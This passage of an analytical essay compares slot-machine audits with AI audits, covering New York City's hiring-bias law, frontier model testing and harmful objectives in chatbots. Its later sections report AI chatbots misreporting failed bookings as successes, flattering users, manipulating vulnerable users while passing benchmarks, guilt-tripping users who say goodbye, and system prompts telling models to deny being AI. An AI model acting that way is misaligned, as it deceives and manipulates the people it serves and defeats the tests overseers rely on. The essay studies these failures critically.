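Researchers have instead compared people who already have gambling problems with people who do not. In the 2013 sound experiment, Dixon and colleagues found that moderate-risk and problem gamblers gave higher estimates of their wins than other players did. Barton and colleagues report one study in which high-risk gamblers had a stronger preference for multi-line games, and several in which problem gamblers' brains responded differently to near misses. Such studies usually include few people with gambling problems.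 *Neurophysiological correlates of near-wins in gambling* reviews 15 studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain, only three of which included problem gamblers.

These comparisons don't show what causes what. Disguised losses may help cause gambling problems, or people who already have gambling problems may choose games with disguised losses and respond more strongly to those losses. Barton and colleagues also cite evidence that people who gamble on machines seek treatment sooner after they start than other gamblers do. But slot machines differ from bingo or horse racing in speed, availability and much else, and nobody has isolated how much these two features contribute.

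How well slot machines support the claim about harmful design therefore depends on what counts as harm to a player. If harm means gambling disorder, the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. If it includes misleading paying customers about how often they win, losses disguised as wins are already harmful, and machines that use them pass the laboratories' tests. Nevada applied something close to the second standard against Universal. Its officials ordered changes to thousands of machines because the displays misled players, and their stated reasons did not depend on proof that anyone had become addicted.

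## How the scope of an AI audit is chosen

Nevada's decision to allow clustering is evidence against the claim that scope tends to follow what is easy to verify. AI audits offer another test of that claim. The field is young, and lawmakers, companies and auditors have disagreed on the public record about what to examine.

Six factors could narrow an audit: the wording of the law, what an auditor can measure repeatably, the access a company grants, who pays for the audit and negotiates its terms, the auditor's own liability, and time. A rival explanation is that auditors start with whatever could do the most damage and leave out what matters less.

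### The impact ratio

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

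The details come from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

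If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. For a tool that only gives scores, the rate is the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

Federal officials have long applied the four-fifths rule to such figures. This rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with it and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

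Suppose that a tool ignores the applications and gives everyone a 40 percent chance of moving forward. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the lower selection rate would typically be about 0.99 of the higher. With 100 of each, the ratio would typically be about 0.87, because luck would separate the rates more. The tool would be useless for hiring, but its audit would usually look good, because the required calculations use only who applied, who moved forward, and their sex and race. The auditor does not have to find out whether the people selected were suited to the job.

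The Department's worked example shows that a tool's purpose matters little to the audit. An employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3 percent of men and 44.7 percent of women score above the median, so women have a ratio of 0.82 to men. White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 to Hispanic applicants, who are the highest-scoring group, and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 to the highest-scoring combination of race and sex. The example includes no definition of culture fit and no evidence that it predicts job performance.

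The Department lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few past applicants for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found cases in which the auditor had made up the applicants' scores with a random number function. A slot machine laboratory runs a similar test to check whether the random number generator is even. In a hiring audit, an even result from made-up scores gives no information about the hiring tool.

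It is reasonable for a bias audit to measure only bias. The law's sponsor, Councilwoman Laurie Cumbo, wanted to curb unjust hiring, and a useless tool that treats everyone alike does not discriminate. Under federal practice, an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 must also justify the selection procedure, so suitability can come up outside the audit. But a candidate who reads that an employer has "audited" its software could easily assume that somebody checked whether it works.

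### The wording of the law

The city's definition of a covered tool determines how many audits take place. To be covered, a tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the Department's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. All three conditions depend on how the employer uses the tool, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit.

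For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop "substantially assist", because employers could use the phrase to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters asked the city to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees who knew how the law came about said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The city did not accept one hiring platform's proposal to replace the independent auditor with an internal team.

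For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

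Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because a published ratio below 0.8 could support a federal discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the city's law at $547,500 a year and note that discrimination cases can cost much more. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached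 the Department. The Department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Stricter enforcement should bring more audits and fewer errors, but employers would still have to publish only the calculations the law requires.

### Repeatable measurement

Lawmakers seem to have chosen the impact ratio because it is easy to verify. The calculation takes one division and uses the race and sex categories from an existing federal report. The Department points out that it is also consistent with existing federal guidelines. The required audit does not cover age and disability, which also matter in discrimination law. Convenience may not be the only reason, since Gerchick and colleagues cite evidence that industry lobbying also kept the law focused on race and sex.

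Even so, auditors do not calculate the ratio consistently. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 54 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the most selected group is supposed to be the denominator. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently and chosen different comparison groups. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside it.

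The larger problem is missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how far the reported ratios could move if the missing data were known. Under the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the figure would be 28 percent.

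As published, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of the ratios in an earlier, smaller set were above 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 is enough to place it in the 53 percent.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The law therefore relies on a measure that often isn't easy to verify in practice, though it seemed to be.

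### Access, payment and liability

Local Law 144 binds employers, but many of them lease their tools from vendors who hold the data and control the model. New York chose this arrangement largely because a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access to data, and one described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". One client had no records of gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. An auditor with such limited access can still calculate an impact ratio from a table of outcomes, but reviewing how the vendor designed the model would take far more cooperation.

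The employer also chooses and hires the auditor. The Department excludes auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but many auditors sell other services. Two of those interviewed said they earned more from preparing companies for audits and related work than from helping with the audit alone. One of them did not think it was the firm's job to satisfy both job candidates and the client. But an audit is not always narrower because the client pays for it. Some published reports went well beyond the required ratios and assessed how the company governed its AI, and some auditors persuaded clients to improve practices that the law does not mention.

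The auditor's own liability probably favors narrow audits, but the evidence is indirect. An auditor who declares a tool fair makes a much broader claim than one who publishes a table of ratios that others can check against the data, and a rejected candidate might challenge the broader claim in court. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. Their main concern is researchers who have to break a company's terms of use to test its security. This shows that legal risk can discourage testing, but it doesn't document an auditor dropping a subject for fear of a lawsuit.

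### The HireVue audit

HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews and job assessments, commissioned a bias audit before any law required one. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil. AI researchers had criticised HireVue's use of facial analysis in 2019, and the phrase "digital snake oil" stuck, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022). HireVue says it stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in 2020.

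ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that the audit covered HireVue's pre-built assessments for early career and campus hires. In January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA in announcing that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and described the audited assessment as a "representative use case". HireVue was therefore asking readers to extend a finding about one kind of test to others that ORCAA had not examined.

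The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports widespread accusations that HireVue was using the audit as a publicity stunt, a practice critics now call audit-washing. It also notes that ORCAA had examined only a test for early career candidates, not HireVue's whole evaluation process.

HireVue had a partial defense. Its announcement said which assessment ORCAA had examined, and ORCAA did more than calculate selection rates. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that the auditors had spoken to job seekers, customers and the data scientists who built the models. By her account in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), the audit raised the possibility that some groups are less comfortable being interviewed by software. If people in those groups stay away, HireVue's data will be skewed before anyone calculates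 a ratio. An auditor could complete the calculations New York City requires without learning of this possible problem. ORCAA advised HireVue to explain the interview and the screening more clearly to candidates.

HireVue also commissioned a review of whether its assessments pick suitable people, a question that Local Law 144 leaves out. Landers (2021), a specialist in the psychology of work, compared the company's video and game assessments with his field's best practices for developing and maintaining such tests. Organisational psychologists have studied this question for decades, so a lack of methods cannot explain its absence from New York's audits. The city did not require an answer, and HireVue paid for one because it wanted customers and candidates to trust its product.

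Later audits of HireVue's tools under Local Law 144 were less informative about individual employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. This may be legal, because the city allows employers to pool their data. But employers can set different passing scores for the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of an audit's data comes from the employer that posted it.

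### Outside testing of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of their developers invite outsiders to test them, often shortly before release, and report some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model and its risks. According to a review by Brundage and colleagues, the testers as of January 2026 were a small group that included the non-profits METR and Apollo Research and the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies.

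Hiring audits follow a formula set by law, but these testers and developers negotiate the scope each time. The table shows which subjects testers covered when developers gave them nonpublic information or access.

| Subject | Outside testing by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks | Main focus |
| Deceptive behavior by the model | Main focus |
| Resistance to prompts that get around safeguards | Some, by specialist organisations |
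| Misuse split across several user accounts | Little |
| Harm that develops over extended use | Usually left out |
| The company's own risk assessment | A few pilots |
| The company's safety and security culture | No known case |

Most testers could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. Developers rarely, if ever, let them see training data or the model's internal workings. Testers rarely got access more than a few weeks before release and often had only days to finish, whereas aircraft certification takes months. Some also had slow connections, strict limits on the number of prompts, and models that changed during the test.

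The short time available limits which questions a tester can answer. A few days may be enough to find out whether a model will explain how to attack a computer network, but a tester cannot observe in that time how six months of talking to a model every evening affects a person.

The contracts, which are almost always confidential, cover scope, access and the right to publish. Testers also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues worry that this puts implicit pressure on testers to soften their conclusions. Many of these authors work for organisations that do such testing, so they know the problem first-hand, but they would also benefit from the larger role they recommend for auditors.

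A few projects had gone further. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, including the company's methods and its description of the safeguards. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered what OpenAI had said privately about its future models. OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss before release. These projects let outsiders see the developer's reasoning, but they still covered dangerous capabilities and sabotage, not how a product affects ordinary users.

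Other researchers study social effects, mostly without special access. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, were covered in 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. Developers' reports covered these subjects sparsely, and outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, developers said such disclosures had low priority unless they helped a product gain users or were necessary for compliance.

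Reuel and colleagues left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because these focus on other subjects, such as biosecurity. This suggests that the testers with the best access concentrate on catastrophic risks, while those with ordinary access cover most of the social ones. The survey also favors subjects that are easier to assess. Researchers can often evaluate its seven subjects without knowing how people will use a model, and it leaves out effects that depend on use, such as changes in trust or inequality.

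### A proposal for company-wide audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development.
- Unintended system behavior, such as a model that deletes important files or pursues the wrong goal.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI, psychosis brought on by AI, and the facilitation of self-harm.

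To avoid abstraction errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, including its models and products, its computing hardware, and how its staff make decisions. A company may submit its best-behaved model and keep riskier ones for internal use. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, and a company may protect its public product well but its research systems poorly. Brundage and colleagues, who have first-hand knowledge of AI testing, think auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". This is nearly the same claim as the one about slot machines.

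The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system with limited inside information. The next level takes at least several months and includes staff interviews and extensive internal documents. The two highest levels would involve years of continuous oversight, and Brundage and colleagues did not consider them feasible yet.

Such an audit could cover product design but would not have to. The fourth category includes harms a product might cause by working as intended, such as dependence. An auditor with access to training processes, decision records and staff could find out what a company had trained its model to maximise and which figures executives watched before a launch. The proposal would also let auditors define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's.

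The auditor would compare the company's practices with the company's policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, company policies only partly cover emergent social phenomena, and the new California and New York laws on frontier AI do not cover them at all. An auditor might therefore find that a chatbot's design makes some users dependent but have no clear standard that the company had failed to meet. The proposal also excludes more gradual effects, such as the loss of skills as people rely on AI for more of their thinking.

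A smaller project suggests that auditors can ask about purpose and design in practice. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a process that covers an AI system from the initial case for building it to its monitoring in use. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects and rates each stage against a list of best practices. Kim and colleagues tried the process on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They found it could identify problems specific to each system. But two trials by its own designers are only early evidence, and neither tool was a consumer product that competes for people's attention.

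### Severity as a rival explanation

The severity of the possible harm explains the choice of subjects in frontier AI testing better than ease of testing does. Testers study whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon because the potential harm is enormous, even though the question is hard to settle and a test that finds nothing does not prove that the danger is absent. It would be much easier for a developer to measure how long people spend with a chatbot, using its own usage records, but outside testers have concentrated on weapons, hacking and deception. Expertise may also play a part, since governments often choose risks that match their national priorities and existing knowledge of security.

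However, access and time, rather than severity, are the more convincing explanations for which parts of these subjects testers leave out. A company's internal use of its models, its safety culture and its ability to detect misuse across several accounts all affect the same catastrophic risks, but outsiders have examined them much less than a model's answers to prompts. A tester can send prompts from outside within a few days but cannot study a company's internal decisions without its consent.

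The New York law is harder to interpret, because racial and sex discrimination is both serious and relatively easy to express as a ratio. Its omission of age and disability is more revealing, because discrimination on those grounds can also deprive people of their livelihoods, so it is hard to argue that the city left them out because they were minor. Existing reporting categories and lobbying are more plausible reasons.

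Ease of verification therefore only partly explains an audit's scope. Lawmakers and companies usually choose the subject of an audit for other reasons, including public concern, the size of the risk and their own interests. Ease of verification matters more afterwards, when the auditor decides which part of the subject to examine with the data, access and time available. Better measurement alone would not bring a harmful design into scope, because somebody with power over the audit would also have to want it examined, as HireVue did when it hired Landers.

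## Harmful objectives in AI products that pass their tests

Leaving a subject out of an audit matters only if the product can do harm in that area. The evidence that slot machines can came from design documents and experiments with players. Most of the evidence about AI concerns chatbots, which people use for companionship and personal advice as well as for work. The clearest case is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew within days, even though it had done well on nearly all its tests.

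### Three levels of objective

A slot machine's maker writes the objective into the mathematics, and the machine carries it out exactly. In an AI product, the system-level objective can mean what the company wants, what the training signal rewards, or what the deployed product does.

Companies state their goals in mission statements, plans and internal targets. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the goal for ChatGPT as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". OpenAI also wants revenue, which may or may not conflict with that goal.

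According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses reinforcement learning to train a model by giving it a prompt, rating the response, and adjusting the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The rating, or training signal, combines several criteria, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Training favors whatever earns a high rating, even if the rating is a poor measure of what the company wanted.

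Training only partly determines how a deployed product behaves. Developers also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally cannot see, and may let the model draw on earlier conversations. Two products that use the same model can therefore treat people differently.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the levels diverge. A chatbot books tickets with a software tool, and the tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The company wants the chatbot to book the ticket or report honestly that the booking failed. The training signal is the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about an error. After training, the chatbot often falsely reported that the booking had succeeded.

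An auditor who read this company's plans would find nothing wrong, because the training signal would look like a sensible measure of customer satisfaction. The harm appears only in what the product does when the tool fails, so the auditor would have to test that situation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By 27 April, the company had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

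The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a company combines its primary signal, P, with user approval, U, as a weighted sum:

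R = w × P + (1 − w) × U

In a made-up example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on P and 0.4 on U, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 on P and 0.9 on U. The candid reply scores higher overall when w is 0.8 (0.72 to 0.58), but the flattering reply scores higher when w is 0.5 (0.70 to 0.60). A company can therefore keep a good signal, add another that is often useful, and end up rewarding flattery.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch.

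| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No problem mentioned in OpenAI's account |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought the behavior slightly off |
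| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process didn't include that work. Managers had to decide whether to launch with good metrics despite the vague unease of a few experts. They launched, and OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call".

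The A/B test, which compared how users responded to the old and new versions, was especially unlikely to catch the problem. One of its measures was the thumbs-up rating, which the update had also used as a reward, so a model trained to win approval should do well on it. A slot machine laboratory's test is similarly limited when it compares a machine's payback with the maker's own figure.

However, OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not have a test for it. A slot machine that disguises losses as wins matches its maker's documents, so it passes a test of conformity. But an auditor who had tested GPT-4o thoroughly against the Model Spec could have failed the update without any new standard.

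In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer at the time, so it can't show whether they regret acting on that answer a month later.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. These promises address the gaps in the April process, but OpenAI would still control the tests and set the standard for passing them.

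The episode is strong evidence that a chatbot can pass its tests and still act against its users' interests. It is weaker evidence that users were harmed, because OpenAI described risks to mental health but did not report how many people, if any, came to harm during those few days.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues published their experiments about six months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained Llama to produce more of the well-rated answers and fewer of the badly rated ones, then repeated the cycle with new conversations.

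The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In one, users described a temptation such as drug use or violence, and the simulated users rated encouragement highly. In the other three, users wanted to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised a political question. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot encouraged drug use, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

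Not every user rewards bad advice, so the researchers also ran a version of the temptation conversations in which only 2 percent of users did. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave them harmful encouragement but behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

Training for approval favors a chatbot that can tell vulnerable users from the rest and treat them differently. Suppose ordinary users approve only of sound advice and the vulnerable 2 percent approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98 percent of users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2 percent. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please all users by giving each group the response it approves of.

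Such a model is hard to detect with an average score. If the pass mark were good conduct in 95 percent of conversations, the model could mistreat every vulnerable user and still pass. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13 percent chance of finding no vulnerable users, since 0.98 to the power of 100 is about 0.13.

Williams and colleagues then tested their models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior. When only 2 percent of the users did, the trained models scored the same as the original model.

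The remedies the researchers tried were also disappointing. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. When the researchers used another model to filter out bad conversations, the booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming success but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about visiting New York in such weather.

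These were simulations of situations in which the researchers expected trouble, and they conceded that one of the four set-ups was unrealistic. The models are far behind those of 2026, although the larger Gemma-2 models they tested behaved the same way. The experiments show that training for approval can produce targeted harm that general tests miss, but they cannot show how often a current chatbot manipulates anyone.

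Williams and colleagues think a developer could detect the more obvious manipulation by having another model examine answers to the kinds of prompts used in training. This suggests that an outside auditor would need access to such prompts, which outsiders usually cannot see, because a standard test may never include the cues that trigger the behavior.

### Emotional appeals at the goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

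People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. Farewells appeared in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations in three collections of real chats, and in more than half of the longest ones. A farewell signals that the app is about to lose the user's attention.

The audit used GPT-4o to play the user in six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the apps' replies to these farewells, 200 from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies were manipulative: 59 percent at PolyBuzz, 57 percent at Talkie, 31 percent at Replika, 26.5 percent at Character.ai and 13.5 percent at Chai. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

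The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They recruited 1,178 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie and then say goodbye. They excluded 17 who failed a comprehension question. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

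| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role play in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user has not given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
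| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five messages kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of up to 14 times, which seems to refer to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, or a little over 80 seconds.

Questionnaire answers suggested that participants stayed out of curiosity in the case of the hint and out of anger in the other cases, rather than for enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three quarters, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed partly to be polite. An engagement figure would count all of these people as retained users.

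Spending another minute or two with a chatbot does little harm, and the experiment did not follow anyone over weeks of use. The experiment is still better evidence than most near-miss research, because the researchers assigned the messages at random and every message had an effect in the same direction. The tactics may also hurt the companies, since in a later experiment they made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it.

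The audit does not show why the apps behave this way. A company may have instructed its model to delay departures, or trained it on data that rewarded long sessions. The model may also have been imitating the clingy characters common in fiction. The researchers picked popular characters at PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users write many of the characters on such platforms. The result from Flourish suggests that a company can avoid the behavior if it wants to, though a single app is a weak basis for comparison.

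### Instructions added at deployment

Companies sometimes write a harmful objective into the system prompt. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, including chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. It classified each instruction as protective of users or problematic, under eight headings such as truthfulness, privacy and freedom from manipulation.

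About 40 percent of the products had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt told the model never to say that it was an AI language model. Another told it to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking" and never let its answer end a conversation. The second instruction comes close to a written objective of keeping people talking, and an auditor could find it by reading a single document.

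The same audit found that nearly all the products had at least one protective instruction, and that the average number more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. Only 24 percent of the products covered all eight headings, however. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective instructions and almost no problematic ones, while some other companies' products had few protective instructions and many problematic ones.

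These figures measure what developers tell their models to do, which may differ from how the models behave. A long prompt has room for more protective instructions than a short one, and a product without a system prompt would score zero for both kinds. The 40 percent also covers many kinds of fault, such as telling a coding tool to assume that a command has worked, so it does not mean that 40 percent of AI products try to hook their users.

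A developer can buy access to a carefully tested model and add instructions that the model's testers never saw. A certificate for the model would not cover those instructions, just as a certificate for a slot machine's random number generator does not cover the rest of the machine.

### The state lawsuits

American states have accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to keep users engaged at the expense of their safety. The Florida Attorney General (2026) filed the first such state lawsuit on 1 June. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more in their own state courts. Newsroom America's *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (2026) relays a newsletter's report that Texas has also sued. The states have yet to prove their allegations.

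*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes the eight October complaints, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also object to the collection of children's data and the behavior of autonomous agents. They present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependence.

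Florida makes the claim about design most directly, describing sycophancy in its complaint as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". Florida alleges that OpenAI did this because longer conversations give it more training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions.

The complaint gives the example of Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern encryption. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. The record is disturbing, but it comes from one user in an extreme situation.

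Some of Florida's broader evidence is less convincing. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". "Yes" is the right answer to many questions, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the answers were sycophantic. Florida also cites a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But lonely people may have chatted more, so this difference doesn't show that heavier use made people lonelier.

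OpenAI's own account of its April 2025 update partly supports the allegation and partly conflicts with it. The company rewarded user approval and launched the update because users liked it. But it described the sycophancy as unintended and removed the update within days, which would be surprising if it had designed the feature to hook people. The states could reply that OpenAI corrected only the most conspicuous form of sycophancy. To settle the matter, a court would need internal records of what the company measured, what it rewarded and what its executives knew.

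OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and offered to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the incidents in the October complaints may predate it. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

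### How far the comparison with slot machines holds

The GPT-4o update resembles a slot machine with disguised losses in that each part can be sound while the whole misleads people. Each of OpenAI's changes looked good separately, and the sycophancy seems to have come from their combination. Component tests are weak protection against either problem.

Most players in the Ontario slot machine experiment preferred the version with sound, although it was more misleading, and users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic model. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a design is harmless, since people may enjoy the feature that misleads them.

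The comparison fails in other respects. A slot machine's odds are written down and fixed, and researchers could analyse every possible outcome of Lobstermania. Nobody can list everything a chatbot might say, and its developer can change how it behaves. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it changed the behavior of a product with hundreds of millions of users by editing a system prompt on a Sunday night. Authentication would also be weaker, because comparing hashes of a chatbot's model would not detect a new system prompt or what the product had stored about a user.

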